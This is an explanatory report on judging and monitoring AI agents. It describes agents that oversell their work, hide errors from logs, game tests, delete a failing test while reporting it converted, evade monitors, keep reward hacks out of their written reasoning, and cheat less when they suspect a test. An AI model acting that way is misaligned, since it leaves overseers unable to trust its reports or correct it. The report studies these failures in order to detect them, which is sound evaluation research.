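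A benchmark's results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. On WebVoyager's tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6 per cent according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0 per cent according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, a smaller agent, the figures were 74.6 and 37.9 per cent. The verifier is strict, so the true rates may lie in between.

### When the human labels are wrong

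Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the outside set, its kappa with the human labels was 0.58 for outcome and 0.43 for process. Kappa between two human annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. The lower figures for process make sense, because people can usually see whether a user got the right product but may reasonably disagree about whether the agent tried hard enough to find it.

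However, the comparison depends on when the annotators gave their verdicts. They judged each run twice, once before reading the verifier's assessment and once after. Individual annotators' first verdicts on outcome had a kappa of only 0.39 with the verifier, which rose to 0.63 after they read its reasoning. They changed about one verdict in six, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure, in runs where the verifier had reported a fault.

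Some of this could be deference to a confident explanation, but the annotators could return to the screenshots, and one described real mistakes they had made. In a search for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, the annotator trusted the agent's answer because it had set the filters correctly, and missed a cheaper car visible in the results. In another run, the annotator missed that the agent had found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. These lapses resemble those people made when reviewing code, and here an AI judge helped correct them.

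Earlier human labels may contain similar errors. An expert on Rosset's team re-examined 30 finished runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes, and rejected eight. In one, the agent was asked to find a picture of a desktop screenshot but chose a screenshot from a phone. The expert applied stricter guidelines than the original annotators, so the eight rejections may not all reflect annotator mistakes. But if many of the success labels are wrong, the judges in the AgentRewardBench study were even less precise than they appeared, because some of the runs they seemed to pass correctly were failures.

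The Universal Verifier is therefore most useful alongside human judges. It catches details that people miss, such as an agent that reported a 6.2 per cent improvement when the page it had read gave 2.8 per cent. People can then decide whether the fault matters, and pass some good runs that the verifier would have failed.

### Did the agent check its work?

Many evaluations also use simple programs, called detectors, to label particular kinds of behaviour in a log. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited several in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*. They gave agents maths problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number in 15 per cent of calls. Because they had planted the errors, they knew what each agent should have noticed.

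One detector marked a run as "verified" if the agent repeated a calculation, so it missed a common way of recovering from an error, which is to correct the number without comment. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent used 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the fault. The detector recorded no verification, and an outcome check would pass the run because the final answer was right. Depending on the model, agents silently replaced the wrong number in 10 to 85 per cent of the cases where the researchers could trace its effect.

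The detector also misclassified loops as checks. A human reviewer agreed with its label in 67 of 81 runs (83 per cent), but found verification in only six. The detector labelled four of these six "verified", but also 12 others, so three-quarters of its "verified" labels were wrong. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.29. The reviewer had chosen many runs because they looked difficult, which probably lowered kappa, but could also see the automatic labels, which probably raised it.

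A better program might not solve this. Two more annotators, working without seeing any labels, also agreed poorly with each other on whether an agent had verified its work, with a kappa of only 0.29. By contrast, the detector for correct final answers matched the human labels every time. An evaluator can't expect an AI judge to apply a concept consistently when people can't. It would be better to ask a narrower question, such as whether the agent repeated a calculation after an unexpected result.

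The researchers then gave agents chemistry problems that required looking up the energies of molecules. When the database returned a wrong value, agents used it in 681 of 702 traceable cases. Three models also stopped checking the calculator. They had repeated between 41 and 70 per cent of the faulty calculations in the maths problems, but repeated none in the chemistry problems. When an agent uses a wrong value from the database, the log contains an orderly calculation based on that value, so a judge that can't look up the right one is no more likely to notice the error than the agent was.

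### Does reasoning text help?

Developers now typically have one advanced model monitor another by reading its actions and its reasoning text, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The AgentRewardBench errors are a reason to be wary of reasoning text. If an agent writes that it has applied a filter, the page itself is better evidence of whether it did. But METR's investigators needed reasoning text to work out why agents had attacked Hugging Face, and there may be no better evidence of what an agent was trying to achieve than what it wrote.

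The value of the text can be measured by giving a monitor the same kind of runs with and without it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses this design. Agents complete a side task, and the researchers count how often a monitor fails to flag the run. With U for that share, the benefit of the reasoning text is

gain = U(text hidden) − U(text visible)

If a monitor missed 40 per cent of side tasks when it saw only the agent's actions, for example, and 15 per cent when it also saw the reasoning text, the text would reduce its miss rate by 25 percentage points. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the relevant thinking the agent writes down, and on whether the monitor checks the text or accepts it as fact. Innocent-looking reasoning text can make a judge more likely to pass bad behaviour, particularly when that text is the main clue, as Brodsky (2026) reports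 in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*.

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the conditions that monitoring depends on. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

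One such property is that models need to write down their working to solve hard problems. The institute tested this with maths problems, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can do more without writing can also leave more out of the record, whether or not it has a reason to hide it.

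The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning text. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figure for how often models omit things in ordinary use, without explicit instructions to do so.

These results make it likely that reasoning text will become less informative, but they don't measure how much the benefit to monitors of reading it has already fallen. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working when nobody tells it not to, unless its training has changed what it writes. So a monitor that catches most bad runs today needs regular re-testing on new models, with the reasoning text both visible and hidden. A shrinking gap between the two results is good news if the monitor has become better at reading actions, but if the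 text now reveals less about bad behavior, the monitor will miss more bad runs even though its accuracy on older logs hasn't changed.

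## How agents come to look better than they behave

A developer who trains an agent on a judge's verdicts, or uses them to choose between agents, gets more of whatever the judge approves. That usually means better work, but it can also mean more bad runs if they look as good to the judge as good ones. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the agent planning to deceive anyone.

### A hand in front of the camera

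In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human judgments. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains the method. From time to time, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that showed more progress towards the goal. A program called a reward predictor learned from these choices, and the agent trained to maximise the predictor's score.

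The method often worked well. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) reports that agents sometimes learned better from people than from the score a programmer had written. But its examples include the robot hand mentioned earlier, which only appeared to grasp objects. People preferred the clips in which it hovered between the camera and the object, so the training reinforced that movement. The OpenAI team could fix the problem only because someone had noticed it, and they did so by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

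Choosing between finished agents has the same effect as training. Suppose the kettle shop is comparing two refund agents, using the judge from the earlier example, which passes 95 per cent of good runs. Agent X breaks the rules in 10 per cent of its runs, and the judge passes 30 per cent of those. Agent Y breaks the rules in 15 per cent of its runs, but it always leaves a green "verified" mark on the customer's page, and the judge passes 90 per cent of its bad runs. Their pass rates are

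X: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885

Y: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.9425

The shop would pick Y, although it breaks the rules half as often again.

### Scoring what the judge believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when people train an agent on runs they can only partly see. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for the 2017 method, which developers now use to train language models. The evaluator sees some observations o, such as a log file, but not everything that happened. From o the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of events s that could have produced it. The evaluator then scores the run by its average value under that belief:

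apparent value = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the true value of the sequence s, and the sum covers every sequence that the evaluator considers possible.

Averaging over all the runs that a policy π produces gives its true score, J(π), and its apparent score, J_obs(π). Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates its runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underrates them. Then

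J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

RLHF raises the left-hand side. An agent can achieve that by doing better work, but also by leading the evaluator to overrate bad runs or to stop underrating good ones. Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, each by comparison with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator overrates the agent more (higher E⁺), and its apparent score is higher.
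- Overjustification: the evaluator underrates the agent less (lower E⁻), but its true score is lower. The agent has sacrificed real value to make a good impression.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. Under this assumption, a policy with the best possible apparent score but not the best true score must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy with the best true score but not the best apparent score. This follows from the equation above. The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

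In the main example, an agent installs graphics software while an evaluator reads the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can try to install CUDA, a software package from the chipmaker Nvidia. It can record any errors in the log, or add a few characters to the command to discard them. If it discards them and the installation fails, the log contains no line about CUDA, just as if the agent had stopped after the drivers.

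Suppose the installation works half the time. As in one of the paper's experiments, a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 (because people dislike having failures hidden from them) and no attempt 0. A success is worth 10, though any other number would give the same comparison. An evaluator who sees no line about CUDA thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure, and so scores the run at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

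| Policy | True score | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|
| Record errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Discard errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5 |

Discarding errors is worse by 0.5 but looks better by 1.0, so RLHF will train the agent to do it. This evaluator gave the correct explanation even odds, so it isn't especially gullible. Hiding a failure no longer benefits the agent only when the evaluator scores the silent log below −5, which requires being more than 83 per cent (5/6) sure that the log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents under evaluators with various levels of suspicion, and in this example the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

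Evaluators can be too suspicious. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which has a true score of 0. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure will score stopping at −5.4. Attempting the installation openly, which usually fails, has a true and apparent score of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5. RLHF will therefore teach the agent overjustification, which here means attempting an installation that isn't worth attempting, just so that the log isn't silent.

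The theorem describes an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and an evaluator whose choices follow consistently from their beliefs. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to do no better. They also assume that the evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy. An evaluator who knew that this agent always discards errors would recognise a silent log as a failure, and the incentive to hide errors would disappear. A developer could approximate this knowledge by inspecting some runs in full and telling evaluators how often silent logs came from failed runs. The estimate would need regular updates, because training keeps changing what the agent does.

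Training can also account for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. This method found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to identify what the evaluator wanted, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

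The theory also leaves out what the agent says about its work, since the evaluator's observations depend only on events in the environment. Real agents write summaries and explanations, and evaluators often accept them, as the AI judges did when they believed a failed search filter had worked.

### More convincing, no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. They used two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and compared each model's work before and after RLHF. During training, they never told the models to mislead anyone.

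For the reading questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In one version, the training reward imitated the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. In another, it imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the researchers didn't have enough human verdicts to imitate. Evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

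The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with higher pay for correct verdicts. Nobody knew whether a given piece of work came from before or after the training. The false positive rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both times:

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | False positives before | False positives after |
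|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier human verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' work was barely more correct after training, but people approved of it more often and were much more likely to accept wrong answers. This wasn't because people had become careless, since on the programming task they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding work that was actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding apparent correctness rather than from RLHF in general.

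The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more plausible. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on running tests, and its faulty programs tended to pass the tests they wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained model's. But it passed the evaluator's own tests, which the untrained model's program failed.

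Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 15 minutes of reading at the speed assumed earlier, so evaluators had to judge most arguments without reading the whole passage. More time would presumably have prevented many of the mistakes, since people with no time limit had set the correct answers. But Wen and colleagues note that people who rate chatbots often spend only about a minute on each verdict.

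The programming result also partly reflects the study's design. The researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests because evaluators write simple tests, and the model learned to pass them. They defend this choice by showing that passing those tests correlated more strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

The models in the study are now very old, and they produced single answers and programs, not agent runs. A run gives the judge more evidence to check, but also more places where a fault can go unnoticed. The study establishes that this kind of training can make people worse at judging a model's work, but it can't show how large that effect is for today's training and people who review agents.

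A probe that was almost perfect at detecting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it (an AUROC of 99.3 per cent) did no better than chance on the RLHF model's bad code. If training on approval has made a model's mistakes more persuasive without giving it any aim to mislead, a probe may have nothing resembling deception to detect.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also remove evidence from the log. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, which didn't contribute to any released model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text as well as its solutions. The model could therefore be penalized more for a shortcut it mentioned than for one it took silently. Cheng (2026) quotes the main findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

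During training, hacking-related wording in the reasoning text fell by 61 per cent. But features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning text rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

To put these figures together, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and that the number of shortcuts grew in line with the suspicious features:

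| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning text | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell by about 10 per cent. Hacking-related wording fell much further, by 61 per cent, so the model may have kept mentioning many shortcuts more briefly or in different terms. A developer who tracked shortcuts by searching for hacking-related words would have thought they had fallen by more than half, although the total had risen by a quarter.

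Google also did a similar run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning text. The wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The drop didn't require the model to decide to keep quiet, because training made it less likely to write the kind of text that had lowered its reward, just as it had made the robot hand more likely to hover in front of the camera.

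At the end of the run, the reasoning text still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it remained worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that this source of evidence might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their training decisions affect it. The advice is hard to follow because penalising bad reasoning is an obvious response to finding it. A developer who doesn't penalise it can keep using the text to detect problems, but has to correct the behaviour some other way.

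### How often agents oversell their work

Experiments show that these effects can happen, but not how common the resulting behaviour is in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives the best available estimate. Transluce analysed 8,600 real sessions between developers and coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff. An AI judge checked each transcript for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means making misleading or overconfident claims about the work, such as calling an unfinished task done. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission.

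The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed signs of malice, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into a live product.

| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't get one to work, so it deleted that test. It acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning text, but in its report to the user it listed the tests as converted, with a tick beside the heading.

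Zhang's headline overselling rate of around 2 per cent applies only to SWE-chat. Combining the two collections would lower it to about 1 per cent. The rates in the two collections could differ because of the users, the tasks or the models. The data can't show which models oversell most, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

At a rate of 1.8 per cent, a developer who runs 50 sessions has about a 60 per cent chance of at least one severe case, if sessions are independent (1 − 0.982⁵⁰). The true rate could be higher. Transluce designed the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it probably misses some. The judge also relies on transcripts, so it can catch an agent that calls its code finished after a test fails, but not one whose code has a defect that no test revealed.

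### Do newer models cheat less?

In December 2026, several outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others. The finding comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and never reported doing so.

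InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The differences are far too large to be chance, and the figures come from an outside company, whereas most public safety data come from developers' own tests. But they compare different companies' models, so they don't show that newer models cheat less than older ones.

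Other evidence suggests an improvement over time. GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as its predecessor on simulated coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the initial training data to the grading of the model's later work. But *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

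One set of tests shows how both could be right. The researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 through a collection of tasks with tempting shortcuts. It hardly ever cheated on most of them and averaged about 10 per cent overall, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In one task where cheating was more common, the researcher then added a line to the instructions, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour:

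| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the line about a test, so part of the improvement seems real. But being told about a test also changed Fable 5.2's behavior much more, and a model that is good at recognizing tests may not need to be told. That makes a low cheating rate in an obvious test weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere for Fable 5.2 than it would have been for Fable 5.1. The study took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative.

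In the same study, the automatic grader correctly marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong when the researcher skimmed the runs. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and that the differences changed what the code did. Someone who read only the explanations would have overruled the grader and recorded a lower cheating rate.

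### Error, overselling and concealment

A false report can come from an honest mistake, from overselling or from deliberate concealment. In the kettle shop, an agent might confuse two customers with similar names and report that the right one had clicked the link. That is an honest error. An agent that sent the link, received no click and still wrote "identity confirmed" in its summary would be overselling. If it wrote "verified" into the identity field because it knew that reviewers check that field, it would be concealing what it had done. All three leave the reviewer with the same false belief, but different evidence can tell them apart:

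| | What the run contains | What a re-test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Nothing that contradicts the report, or something the agent misread | The agent corrects the report when it sees the evidence |
| Overselling | Evidence against the report, which the agent had seen | The false claim appears whether or not anyone will check |
| Deliberate concealment | Steps to hide the truth, or reasoning about what a reviewer can see | The false claim becomes rarer when the agent expects a check |

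Sometimes the reasoning text makes it hard to read an agent's misbehavior as a mistake. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a model that received an unexpected response from a tool. Its reasoning text included a rule that applied and a way to comply with it. The model broke the rule anyway, hid this from the user, and reasoned about the concealment and about what evaluators could observe.

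If an agent's reasoning shows no plan to mislead, that is only weak evidence that its report is accurate. *Why do models task game* (2026) studied models that take actions which only appear to complete a task. Their reasoning before a misleading report often showed no sign of a plan to mislead, and a typical line was "Let me summarize what I've done." The study leaves open whether this reflects an intention to deceive or a habit that produces false reports. One model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, also made optimistic rough calculations and excuses in its reasoning until it had apparently persuaded itself that it might have succeeded. Its report then repeated the mistaken conclusion in its reasoning.

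Asking the agent isn't reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. An evaluator can use a confession as evidence but can learn very little from a denial. The log may also be wrong, as were the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack that contained falsified entries.

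A re-test can provide better evidence by changing what the agent believes about who will check its work. In one of the task-gaming experiments, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a set of charts load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The automatic check on speed and appearance was switched off. The model was instructed to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft if it missed the target.

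In 2 of 77 runs, the model recognised that nothing would catch a change in the charts' appearance and submitted altered charts as finished. In one of these runs, it had already undone such changes twice. It finally cut the time to 143 milliseconds, but its charts were only a 7.7 per cent match for the original, and its description of the work didn't mention the difference. The researchers found that the model's beliefs about oversight affected how often it cheated, so a fixed habit can't fully explain the cheating, at least for this model and task. They make no claim about how much cheating in general results from such beliefs.

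Sensitivity to oversight doesn't prove concealment, because an agent that expects a check might also work more carefully and make fewer honest errors. An evaluator can separate these explanations by holding the work constant and varying only the report. Another of the study's experiments comes close to this. The researchers gave models a finished run in which an improvement had caused a test to fail, then asked them to describe the changes. Every model started from the same log, which included the failed test, so differences in the quality of the work couldn't affect the result.

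An evaluator could take this further by telling the agent in half the trials that someone will rerun the tests. Suppose the agent leaves the failure out of 40 per cent of its reports when it expects no check, and 10 per cent when it expects one. The work is the same in both cases, so more careful work can't explain the difference. The agent might still have reread the log more carefully when it expected a check, so the evaluator should also ask it, in separate trials, whether any tests failed. If it always answers correctly, it can find the failure, and the 30-point difference is strong evidence that what it reports depends on whether it expects anyone to find out.

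The distinction affects what a developer should do. Better tools and clearer instructions can reduce honest errors, and rewarding accurate reports of failure should reduce overselling. Concealment is harder to train away, because penalising every case that a judge catches also favours any concealment that the judge misses. The developer therefore needs a check on the agent's conduct that never feeds back into its training.
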